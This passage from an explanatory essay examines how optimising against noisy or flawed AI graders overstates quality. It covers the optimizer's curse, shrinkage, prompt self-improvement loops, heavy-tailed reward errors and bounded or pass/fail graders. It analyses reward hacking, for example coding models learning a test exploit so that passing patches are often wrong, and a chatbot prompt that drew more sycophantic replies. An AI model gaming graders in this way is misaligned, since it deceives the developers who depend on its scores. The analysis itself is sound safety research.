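As n goes from 100 to 10,000, the overstatement and the true value each grow by 0.95. Noise does make selection less effective, since the best of 100 patches chosen by this grader is only about as good as the best of 16 chosen by a perfect one. But in this model, a larger n never makes the chosen patch worse on average.

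### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the overstatement its name. The paper is about decision analysis, in which an analyst estimates the value of each option and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Someone who always follows such advice should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

This result doesn't need normal distributions. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let i be the option with the highest score and j the option that is truly best. Then

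$$U_i - V_i \;\ge\; U_i - V_j \;\ge\; U_j - V_j.$$

The first step holds because j is at least as good as i, and the second because i scored at least as high as j. The true values alone determine which option is j, so j's error averages zero. The chosen option's error must therefore average zero or more.

With three equally good options and normal noise, the disappointment averages 0.85 standard deviations of the noise, and with ten options it averages 1.54. It is smaller when the options differ in value. If three options are spaced one standard deviation of the noise apart in value, the best one gets the highest estimate 73% of the time, but the disappointment still averages 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case. After a reader found an error in the simulation, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures, which now fall much more slowly as the options move apart.

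Their remedy is to set a prior on the true values, compute the posterior mean of each option, and choose the option with the highest one. The average disappointment is then zero. In the normal model, the posterior mean is the discounted score. A patch that came first out of 100 needs no further correction for selection, because its discounted score is already the average true value of all patches with the same raw score.

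*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) explains an exception in the context of product experiments at Meta. The prior is enough when each candidate is a fresh draw with its own true effect, but not when a team tests one fixed change repeatedly and uses only the tests that passed. An example of the second case is a developer who reruns a flaky test suite on the same patch until it passes and reports only the last run.

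### Goodhart's curse

Smith and Winkler's analyst has noisy estimates of what she wants, whereas a proxy reward only stands in for what its designers want. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, combines the two problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term for the tendency of an optimiser that aims only at a high proxy score, U, to end up where U exceeds the true value, V. This can happen even if the optimiser isn't looking for errors, because upward errors are most common among very high scores, and a wider search finds more of them.

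Arbital also splits X into two gaps, one between the score U and a formal target T that U may estimate with uncertainty, and one between T and V, which the designers hope are the same. More data, such as reruns of a flaky test suite, brings U closer to T but doesn't reduce any gap between T and V. A system that learns well can therefore become nearly certain about its score while the score is still wrong by the designers' standard.

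According to the article, nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. It also gives a counterexample from Scott Garrabrant. If U and V are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the highest U is the best strategy for getting a high V. The chosen V will be less extreme than the chosen U but probably still very high.

### Why equal noise calls for a discount only

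Garrabrant's observation follows from the formula. When every patch has the same prior and the same noise, the discount multiplies every score by the same positive number, so the patch with the highest score also has the highest expected value. A developer who stops at 100 samples for fear of the curse gives up 0.95 units of true value in exchange for a smaller overstatement. She might reasonably stop to save compute, but not because of the noise. A grader that only compared patches in pairs would produce no estimates that could overstate a patch's value, yet with the same noise it could lead her to the same choice.

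The discount matters when she compares the winner with something outside the ranking. Suppose merging a patch is worthwhile only if its value is at least 2. The best of 100 patches scores 3.55 on average, but its expected true value is only 1.77. If she took the score at face value, she would merge a patch that she should have rejected or kept trying to improve, even though the ranking was right.

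### Unequal noise

The ranking itself changes when some scores are noisier than others. For example, with the same standard normal prior, we can compare a patch scored by a thorough test suite with one that passed a few quick checks.

| | Score | Standard deviation of noise | Discount factor | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough suite | 2 | 0.5 | 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Quick checks | 5 | 3 | 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 | 0.5 |

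Selection on raw scores would pick the second patch, and in larger pools it systematically favors noisier scores. Neyman imagines a thousand trials with noise of 1 and a thousand with noise of 3, all testing interventions drawn from the same distribution of quality. The ten highest results will almost certainly all come from the noisy trials. The top noisy result scores about 10.2 and has an expected quality of 1.0, while the top precise result scores about 4.6 and has an expected quality of 2.3. Even if the interventions in the noisy trials were one standard deviation better on average, the best choice would probably still come from the precise trials.

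Choosing the option with the highest raw score can do worse than choosing at random. In an example from Arbital, five actions are each worth 10, with a noise of 2 in their estimates, and five are each worth −20, with a noise of 100. One of the bad actions has the highest estimate about nine times in ten, so choosing by estimate yields about −17 on average, compared with −5 for a random pick. In this example, the worse actions also have the noisier estimates. Graders could have the same problem if strange outputs tend to be both bad and hard to score.

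The correction requires knowing how noisy each score is, and often nobody does. Neyman works through a case where half the trials have noise of 1 and half have noise of 3, with no labels to distinguish them. A high result is then evidence that the trial was a noisy one. As the result rises to about 2.5, expected quality rises to 0.64, but by 4.5 it has fallen back to 0.52. It rises again at higher results only because the noise in this example cannot exceed 3, which keeps expected quality at about a tenth of a very high result. When Neyman lets the noise follow a log-normal distribution, which has no upper limit, expected quality peaks at a result of about 2.8 and then keeps falling. Uncertainty about the noise level gives the error heavier tails than a normal distribution has, so a high score can imply lower expected quality than a moderate one.

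### When candidates share an error

So far we have treated each patch's error as independent. In practice, all the patches for one bug are run on the same tests, so they share part of their error. We can split the error X into C, which is the same for every patch, and E, which is specific to each one. C raises or lowers all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which patch ranks first.

Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen option is overestimated three times in four, because this happens whenever at least one option is overestimated. If the errors always coincide, the chosen option is overestimated only half the time, and there is no disappointment on average. As an example of options with shared errors, they mention different ways of developing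 one oil field, whose values all depend on the same estimate of how much oil is there.

In the example with unit variances, suppose half of the error variance is shared. The best of 100 patches then has an average score of 3.07 and an average true value of 2.05. With no shared error, the averages are 3.55 and 1.77. Selection works better with shared error because less of the difference between scores is noise. The developer's estimate of how good the winner is remains uncertain, though, because the shared error C would not average out even if she sampled a million patches for that bug.

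An error shared by some scores does harm when they are compared with scores that don't share it. Suppose a company has the best patch for each of a thousand bugs but can review only fifty, so it takes the fifty with the highest scores. It will tend to choose bugs whose tests are lenient, because leniency cancels out when comparing patches for the same bug but not when comparing patches for different bugs.

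### Self-improvement loops

Some AI systems now improve themselves by proposing changes and keeping those that score better on a small set of test items. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the normal model to these systems. (The winner's curse is this problem in auctions, where the winning bidder probably overestimated the item's value.) In the paper's loops, a language model works from a written instruction. A model proposes K rewrites of it, and the best-scoring rewrite replaces the current instruction if its measured gain is positive.

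Here V is a rewrite's true gain in accuracy over the current instruction, and U is the gain measured on the test items. The errors are partly shared, because all the rewrites face the same items and the same current instruction. Before any decision to accept, the measured gain of the best of K rewrites exceeds its true gain on average by

$$\mathbb{E}[U - V] = \frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}}\;\kappa_K + \mathbb{E}[C],$$

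where $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_E$ are the standard deviations of the true gains and of the individual errors, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, about 1.03 for K = 4. With unit variances and K = 100, the first term is the 1.77 in the table above. The second term is zero if each round uses fresh test items.

Accepting only positive gains adds a further bias. Suppose a rewrite lowers true accuracy by e, and the noise has a standard deviation of e. The error averages zero over all possible test sets, but the loop accepts the rewrite only when the error is larger than e. This happens 16% of the time, and in those cases the error averages 1.53e, so the loop records an average gain of about 0.53e for a change that lowers true accuracy by e. If all the rewrites are equally harmful and each round uses fresh items, the system gets steadily worse while every accepted change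 looks like an improvement.

The claim that equal noise doesn't call for less optimisation holds for ranking the rewrites, but the loop can also keep the current instruction, which has a gain of exactly zero with no noise and so needs no discount. If the rewrites have an average effect of μ and independent errors, the best single step is to accept a rewrite only when its measured gain is above −μ·var(X)/var(V), where X is the noise and V is the true gain. In one pilot on a question-classification task, later rewrites had an average effect of −9.4 points with a standard deviation of 7.1. With a noise of 8 points, which is plausible for 16 test items, the threshold would be about 12 points, so a lead of one item, or 6.25 points, should not be enough to accept a rewrite.

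Hu and Tang tested this with Alibaba's small open-weight Qwen models on two classification tasks and a set of school maths problems. The models proposed four rewrites of an instruction at a time, and Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites did, depending on the setting. In the pre-registered runs, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the items the loop used to score rewrites than on the held-out items when the loop used 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256.

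The model's predictions were about right on average, though they were off by several points in both directions for individual settings. For changes accepted in the first round with 16 items, the measured gain exceeded the true gain by 9.1 points, and the model predicted 9.0. Measured gains were also too high when a newer language model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from an instruction that was already good. In loops with 16 items, the measured gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on the two classification tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser, the measured gain on one task with 16 validation items was 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2.

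None of the other acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tried in complete runs reliably beat simple greedy acceptance. With 16 items, a rule based on the posterior mean, with a prior from pilot runs, ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1). Choosing a rewrite on half the items and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below, a difference within the noise. A conventional significance test rejected so many real improvements that it lost 7.4 and 12.3 points on question classification with the two model sizes.

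One likely reason is that the loops used the same items in every round. An instruction that won partly by luck keeps its lucky score, which a new rewrite then has to beat. This already acts as a threshold, so adding another may only block real improvements. With 16 items, accepted changes overstated their gains by 5.2 points when the current instruction had itself been selected on those items, compared with the 9.7 points implied by the fresh-item model. Hu and Tang don't claim to have isolated the cause, and drawing new items each round did not improve the final result in the one setting where they tried it.

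Measuring progress accurately was easier than choosing better instructions. Scoring only the first and latest instructions on 64 items that the loop never used removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This took a tenth as much work as evaluating the candidates. Using more items for selection improved the choices on question classification, where the smaller model's true gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 items to 24.2 with 256, but made no detectable difference on the maths problems. These held-out scores use the same answer keys as the loop, so they can reveal errors from having too few items but not errors in the keys.

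### Where the prior could come from

Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian remedy requires someone to supply the probability distributions. One source is the set of candidates itself. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's method is an example of hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In such an analysis, the results for all the options together can inform the prior for each one. The variance of the scores is var(V) + var(X), so if we know the variance of the noise, we can subtract it to get the variance of the true values.

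Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, did this for a mental-health chatbot. Over eight rounds, they compared new system prompts with the current one on live users and adopted the version with the largest increase in the share of users who came back the next day. Chained together, the measured gains came to a total improvement of 29.4%. They then fitted a prior to all 19 candidates, including those not adopted. The true effects had an estimated mean of 1.02% and a standard deviation of 1.88%, while the average measurement error was 3.05%, so most of the variation in measured effects was noise. After shrinkage, the total improvement fell to 13.2%.

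Shrinkage also changes a ranking in their data. The first round's winner had a measured gain of 5.91% with a standard error of 5.00%, and the gain shrinks to 1.63%. The fifth round's winner had a smaller measured gain, 5.12%, but its standard error was only 2.43%, so the gain shrinks to 2.56%.

Mudd and colleagues checked this kind of correction against replications of 167 product tests at Meta. Shrinking the results towards a common mean reduced the average error by 12% compared with using the uncorrected results. Letting the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments, to protect against a badly chosen prior, reduced it by 21%. This is decent evidence that an approximate prior is better than none when candidates resemble earlier ones.

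Both methods estimate the noise from sampling error alone, which is their main weakness as a way to estimate V. Suppose V and the error X each have variance 1, and 0.3 of the error variance is random while 0.7 is systematic. A developer who estimates the noise by rerunning the tests will find 0.3 and attribute the remaining 1.7 to real differences in value. Her discount factor will be 0.85 when it should be 0.5. She will expect the highest-scoring of 100 patches to be worth 3.0, but it will be worth 1.77 on average.

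The chatbot had a similar problem. In the fourth round, one candidate prompt had an acceptable effect on retention, but 13.8% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7% for the current prompt. Zhu and colleagues were able to exclude it because they measured sycophancy separately, since applying shrinkage to the retention figures would not have revealed the problem.

Estimating all of X requires measuring V by other means on a sample of outputs, as METR's maintainers did when they reviewed patches. One can then fit V to U directly, without separating luck from systematic error. Beyond the calibrated range, the resulting discount holds only if the same straight line continues.

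Arbital warns that a wide enough search will also find mistakes in the prior or the noise estimates and favour the outputs that benefit from them. In the earlier example, the patch with a score of 5 and a noise of 3 had an expected value of 0.5. If the developer mistakenly estimated the noise at 0.5, she would calculate an expected value of 4, and the patch would move to the top of the corrected ranking.

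## Rare large errors, and errors that depend on the true value

When noise is normal and independent of quality, a developer who samples more patches gets a better patch on average, but this result depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose instead that the true value V is standard normal and a grader's score equals V for 999 outputs in 1,000. The other one, regardless of its quality, gets a huge positive error. These errors vary so much that when a batch contains several, the output with the largest error gets the highest score, whatever its value.

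If a batch contains an output with a large error, that output ranks first, and its expected value is 0, the reference policy's average. Otherwise, the output with the highest true value ranks first. The top-ranked output's average value is therefore the probability that the batch has no large error, multiplied by the average maximum of n standard normal draws.

| n | Chance of no large error | Average value of the truly best output | Average value of the top-scoring output |
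|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 3.24 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 3.85 | 0.00 |

The winner's value peaks at around n = 130 and then falls, so the developer now has a reason to stop sampling even if computation is free. If she knew how the grader fails, she could discard any output that scores above 6, since almost no score without the error is that high. But she may well not know, because if she reviews 300 random outputs, there is a 74% chance that none of them has the error and the grader will appear to work correctly.

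### Light and heavy tails

Whether selection fails this way depends largely on the error's *tail*, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. The probability that the error exceeds x is $\bar F(x)$. The error is *heavy-tailed* if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $e^{ax}\bar F(x)$ grows without limit for every a > 0, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Normal distributions have light tails, while power laws and log-normal distributions have heavy ones. A standard normal error that exceeds 4 has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 5, compared with 51% for a power-law error with $\bar F(x) = x^{-3}$.

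The tails also determine what an extreme score is likely to consist of. An output could score 8 because V and X are both 4, or because V is 0 and X is 8. If V and X are both standard normal, the even split has about 9 million times the probability density of the single large error. If both have densities proportional to $e^{-\sqrt{|x|}}$, which is heavy-tailed, the single large error is about 3 times as dense as the even split, and for a score of 800 it is over 100,000 times as dense. With heavy tails like these, a high total usually comes from one extreme component, and if the error has the heavier tail, that component is nearly always the error.

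### High scores at almost no KL divergence

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the outputs on which people checked the score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this protection can fail when the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed. For any target score, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

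The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a threshold t, raise the total probability of all outputs that score above t to c/t, and scale down the rest to compensate. The boosted outputs all score more than t, so for large t the average score rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is approximately

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)},$$

where $\bar F$ is now the tail of the score. With a heavy tail, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t increases while the gain stays at c or above. For example, let $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$ and c = 10. Giving 1% of the probability to scores above 1,000 costs about 0.15 nats. Giving one part in 100,000 to scores above a million costs about 0.0003 nats. If the scores were standard normal, 0.15 nats could raise the average by at most 0.55, and raising it by 10 would cost 50 nats.

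A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so Kwa and colleagues also had to show that a token-by-token policy can produce this distribution over whole texts. It can, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text and the score depends only on the finished text.

If V is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy must have almost the same average V. The policy in the proof therefore has an enormous score but almost no gain in true value. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. "Catastrophic" here means that the whole benefit of optimisation is lost, although V does not fall below its starting value.

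The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed KL penalty, the score and KL divergence would more likely rise together. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a target. Making a policy's extreme errors larger raises the score but also increases the divergence. To stay at the target, training has to make those errors rarer or let quality fall. Once the score is large, letting quality fall lowers it much less than making the errors rarer would.

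Kwa and colleagues demonstrated the failure on Pythia 1B, a small open language model, with a reward model standing in for V. They added an artificial heavy-tailed error to its score, based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training with a KL target of 0.5, the language model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat too often. Later, "the" filled its answers and the score passed a billion. Limiting the size of rewards would have prevented this, and they don't claim that every heavy-tailed reward leads to it.

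KL divergence stays small for these policies because it averages the logarithms of the probability ratios, and even an enormous ratio has a modest logarithm. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Rényi divergence, which in its order-2 form averages the ratios before taking the logarithm. The policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has an order-2 divergence of about 11.5, and this grows as t increases. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a family of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits how far the score can rise. In their experiments, stronger forms of the Rényi penalty also kept the score closer to a stand-in for true value than KL did. Limiting the score rules out runaway errors, but does not by itself make V rise.

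With light tails and independent error, the result is much better. For a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{U/\beta}$ and rescales. Since U = V + X, this factor is $e^{V/\beta}$ times $e^{X/\beta}$, and if X is independent of V, the second part has the same average at every level of quality. The distribution of V therefore changes exactly as it would if the developer had trained on V itself. If V is standard normal, its average becomes 1/β, so weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues state this for any light-tailed X and V where V has no upper bound. (The argument here needs tails that fall faster than every exponential, as normal tails do, or the reweighting breaks down at small β.)

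### Selecting on a high score

The same contrast appears without a KL penalty, when a developer keeps every output that scores at least t. An output of value v is kept if its error is at least t − v, so an output of value 2 is $\bar F(t-2)/\bar F(t)$ times as likely to be kept as one of value 0. The last column of this table assumes that V is standard normal and independent of the error.

| Error | Ratio at t = 10 | Ratio at t = 100 | Average V as t grows |
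|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 80 million | $10^{86}$ | Rises without limit |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | Levels off at 1 |
| Power law, $\bar F(x) = x^{-3}$ | 1.95 | 1.06 | Returns to 0 |

If errors are normally distributed, an output of value 0 needs a much rarer error to reach the threshold than an output of value 2 does, and the difference grows with the threshold. If errors follow a power law, an error of 100 is nearly as likely as an error of 98, so a threshold of 100 hardly distinguishes good outputs from mediocre ones.

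Kwa and colleagues prove both extreme cases in general. In the light-tailed case, they compare outputs worth less than some number c with outputs worth more than c + 1. As t rises, the odds of the first group against the second shrink to zero. This holds for any c, so the average value grows without limit. In the heavy-tailed case, the ratio approaches 1 across the ordinary range of V, so selection leaves that part of the distribution unchanged. Most of the proof then deals with the other ways to get a high score. A fairly large V combined with a fairly large X is rarer than one huge error, and so is a huge V alone, under the assumption that V's tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's.

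In simulations of best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples, they gave the value V twice the standard deviation of the error X, so score and value had a correlation of about 0.89 over all outputs. With normal error, V rose throughout. They also tested six combinations with log-normal or Student-t errors, which are heavy-tailed. In five of these, V peaked at around n = 100 to 1,000 and then declined, and in the sixth it peaked much later. Many developers would consider 0.89 a good correlation for a grader, but it did not prevent the decline in those five cases.

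### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same question by examining how well score and value correlate within the top fraction α of outputs by score as α shrinks. In the *weak* form of Goodhart's law, the correlation falls to zero and further optimisation is useless. In the *strong* form, it becomes negative and further optimisation does harm.

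When V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, they find the weak form, with V rising at first and then staying level. When the error follows a power law, V rises, then falls sharply back towards its average over all outputs. Within the selected group, the correlation turns negative. To see why, let the error's density fall as $x^{-k}$. Once the threshold m is high enough, outputs of value v that pass it have an average score of

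$$m + \frac{m-v}{k-2}.$$

Among outputs that pass, the average score is higher for smaller v. A bad output needs a larger error to pass, and when errors follow a power law, the larger the error needed, the more the actual error exceeds it on average. The passing outputs with the highest scores therefore tend to be the worst.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough warning from this case that harm can begin once α falls to about the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the value's. If the overall correlation is 0.99, this ratio is 0.14, so keeping fewer than the top 14% could already be counterproductive. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. But these figures depend on V having an upper limit. In an example where V also followed a power law, with a lighter tail than the error's, the ratio was 1/256 but the strong form appeared only around the top one in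 four million. If V has the heavier tail, the score remains an excellent guide to V at the top.

A vanishing correlation can also be harmless. When value and error are both normally distributed, the correlation within the top group goes to zero because the selected scores lie in a narrow range, but V keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case *benign* and define the other two by V. In their weak form, the average V stays below its maximum, and in their strong form, it falls to its minimum. Catastrophic Goodhart would count as weak by this definition, because V returns to the reference average. The power-law case with a bounded V is strong by the earlier definition, although its V also returns to the reference average.

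### The tails of real reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's texts were both close to normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier.

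Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also searched for them with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which repeatedly swaps tokens, using the reward model's gradients to choose swaps that should raise the score. The best text it found scored only about 2.2 and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that wrote this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of over 13 nats and would gain less than 0.03 in average score. Keeping only the highest-scoring one in 600,000 of Llama's outputs would result in the same KL divergence. The search therefore found nothing resembling the theorem's enormous scores at low KL divergence, although a stronger search might.

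Newer measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined partial solutions that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote for a competition maths problem. For each of two representative cases, it plots 5,000 scores from a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The bulk of each distribution was often skewed, but the upper tail closely followed a truncated normal curve. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) treats the tail as varying from prompt to prompt. Its method estimates a tail index for each prompt from the sampled scores and adjusts how it selects answers to match.

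Such estimates are easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated the tail index ξ of toxicity scores for text from four open models. This index is positive for power-law tails, zero for tails that fall off roughly like those of an exponential or normal distribution, and negative for distributions with a hard upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.

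Even in the large sample, ξ was artificially high, at around 0.9 to 1.2, because the scores cannot exceed 1 and pile up near that limit. Values that high would normally indicate very heavy tails. When Zhou converted each score s to log(s/(1 − s)), which has no limit, ξ was between −0.18 and 0. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ between two models takes at least 1,570 observations beyond the threshold from each model, or about 31,000 outputs per model if the threshold is the top 5%. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a tail distribution or check whether the result was stable across thresholds.

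All these studies measured the tail of the score, but the theorems are about the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error, because V and X could both be heavy-tailed and still sum to a light-tailed score only if their extremes cancelled. That seems reasonable for the range sampled. But if one output in 100,000 had a huge error, a sample of 16,000 outputs would have an 85% chance of including none of them.

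Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know the error's tail in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal as a formula. They conclude that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. The premise is partly right. People can judge V on a sample without a formula, as METR's maintainers did, but the sample can't rule out rare errors. Even 300 reviews with no large errors are consistent with a large-error rate of 1%. The conclusion still needs further support, because not knowing the tail isn't evidence that it is heavy.

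### Errors that depend on the true value

Gao and colleagues had already seen true quality rise and then fall as they optimised against reward models, which is hard to explain if errors have light tails. If value and error were independent and the score exactly normal, both would have to be normal too, and every extra point of score would add the same fraction of a point to V. A decline is also impossible for any independent error whose log-density is concave, including exponential error, because raising the score then always shifts the odds towards outputs of higher value.

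A light tail alone does not guarantee this. If the rare errors in the example that opened this section came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1,000, the combined error would be light-tailed, but V would still collapse by n = 10,000. By the theorem, V would eventually recover, but only at extremely large n. However, errors of that size in one output in 1,000 would have shown up in the samples from Starling, and nothing like them did.

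Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that error and value depend on each other. A policy that optimises for high error may achieve it through features that people dislike, such as padding in overlong answers. They mention two other possibilities: a better search would find heavy tails in open reward models, or the models Gao and colleagues used at OpenAI had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

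They also show that the good result can fail without independence. Let V be standard normal. When V is between −1 and 1, let the error be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and otherwise let it be zero. The error is unbiased and light-tailed at every value of V. Even so, a very high score almost always belongs to a mediocre output with a large error, because a normal variable with standard deviation 2 reaches extreme values far more often than V does. The average value is 0.74 among outputs that score above 1, but only 0.32 among those that score above 4.

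As the threshold rises, the average V climbs slowly towards 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because selection still favours the best outputs within the noisy band. Their point still holds, since no amount of selection raises the average above 1. If the noisy band ran from −1 to 0, the limit would be 0 and the gain would vanish, as they say. If it ran from −2 to −1, the limit would be −1, which is worse than not selecting at all. If the same noise affected every output, the average would rise without limit, so making the grader perfectly accurate about the best outputs has made it a worse target for strong optimisation.

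El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case. Their error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of V, but its tail is slightly heavier when V is lower. As selection becomes stricter, the selected outputs increasingly come from the values of V where extreme errors are most common. Because V has no lower limit, the average V of the selected outputs goes to minus infinity. A developer who checked the grader's bias and spread separately for good and bad outputs would not detect the problem.

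In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, V is never negative and large errors occur mainly when V is close to zero, so selection drives V to zero. Surprisingly, V falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. So when error and value are dependent, the weight of the tail no longer determines how bad the outcome will be. That depends on which outputs have the largest errors.

Error that depends on the true value isn't always harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi also consider a case where value and error are jointly normal and correlated. If V has the larger variance, average V still rises without limit as the score increases, and a negative correlation can even help, because an output then needs a higher V to reach a given score. Average V is a linear function of the score in this model, so it can't first rise and then fall. A decline like the one Gao and colleagues observed requires the relation between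 error and value to change as the score increases.

### Are bounded graders safe?

If a grader gives marks between 0 and 1, or just pass and fail, its errors can't be enormous, which rules out the theorem's unlimited score at almost no KL. Kwa and colleagues say that bounded rewards prevent catastrophic Goodhart, and researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip each reward to between −1 and 1. But the bound has to apply to each output. If a developer instead applies a bounded function to the average score, a policy with heavy-tailed scores can get close to the maximum with almost no KL, and so with almost no gain in V. Clipping can also distort the goal. For example, a trading agent whose rewards are clipped has no incentive to pay attention to huge gains or losses.

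Compressing scores into a bounded range doesn't change which output best-of-n picks if the order stays the same. A cap changes the choice only by creating ties. Suppose the developer in the opening example caps every score at 2 and picks at random among the outputs at the cap. About 23 accurately scored outputs reach the cap for every one with a large error, so the average value of her pick stays near 2.3 however large n becomes. With a cap of 4, outputs with large errors outnumber accurately scored ones by about 30 to 1, and the average falls to about 0.1. The cap helps only if she sets it where accurate high scores are still much more common than large errors.

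A pass/fail grader is the extreme case. Suppose that 30% of a coding model's patches are correct and all of these pass, while another 0.3% pass by exploiting a flaw in the tests. Then 99% of passes are correct. If the developer samples a million patches and keeps a random pass, it still has a 99% chance of being correct, because pass/fail scores don't rank one pass above another.

Now suppose she trains the model on the test results until 40% of its patches are correct and another 40% pass by using the exploit. The pass rate has risen by 50 points, but the share of correct patches has risen by only 10. The grader hasn't changed, and its errors are no larger than before. Yet if she releases only patches that pass, the share of released patches that are correct has fallen from 99% to 50%.

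The change doesn't require a large KL divergence either. If the model's behaviour within each of the three groups (correct, exploiting and failing) stays the same, moving to the new proportions takes about 1.8 nats, roughly the formula's value for best-of-16.

If training made every passing patch more likely by the same factor, the ratio would stay at 99 to 1. The ratio can shift because a model applies what it learns on one bug to others. On a hard bug, perhaps one patch in 1,000 is correct and three in 1,000 use the exploit, so three quarters of the rewarded patches are exploits. A correct repair of that bug may be of little use elsewhere, while the same exploit may work on every bug with similar tests.

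Before training, a correct patch was 233 times as likely to pass as an incorrect one, but afterwards it is only 1.5 times as likely. How strongly a pass indicates that a patch is correct therefore depends on the policy that wrote the patch. The developer measured the 99% on the old policy, so to get a figure for the trained model she has to review a new sample of its passing patches.

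## What can be guaranteed about optimising a fixed proxy

The developer in that example learned that a pass had lost most of its value as evidence only by reviewing the trained model's patches. She would rather know before training how hard she can optimise against a grader. Several theorems address this question for a *fixed* proxy, which she writes or fits once and does not revise while the system optimises it. Each theorem requires her to know something about how the score relates to the intended value, so it is useful only to the extent that she can realistically know this.

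### Proxies that cannot mislead

The best guarantee one could hope for is that training never raises the score while lowering the intended value. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a score and an intended value *hackable* on a set of policies if one policy in the set has a higher average score than another but a lower average value. If no such pair exists, they are *unhackable*, and the guarantee holds for any training within the set. The definition makes no assumption about which policies training visits, because nobody can reliably predict the path of reinforcement learning.

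A constant score is trivially unhackable because it never ranks one policy above another, and so is a score that orders all policies exactly as V does. To see whether other scores can be unhackable, Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. If the score counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms, so the score and the owner's values are a hackable pair. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, none of the eight sets of rooms the robot could clean outscores a set the owner prefers.

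Ignoring differences in importance can also be harmless. If the owner values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, and the score counts each as 1, there is again no reversal. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the attic and bedroom together outscore it by 2 to 1 although they are worth only 2.5. Even with three rooms, it is hard to tell by eye which simplifications are safe.

The safe ones also depend on the robot choosing among eight definite plans. A language model chooses among probabilities, and this changes the answer. Suppose a broken patch is worth 0, a working patch 1, and a patch that is also readable 3, and the tests pass exactly the patches that work. No patch ever outscores a better one. Now compare two models:

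| | Pass rate | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes working but unreadable patches | 100% | 1.0 |
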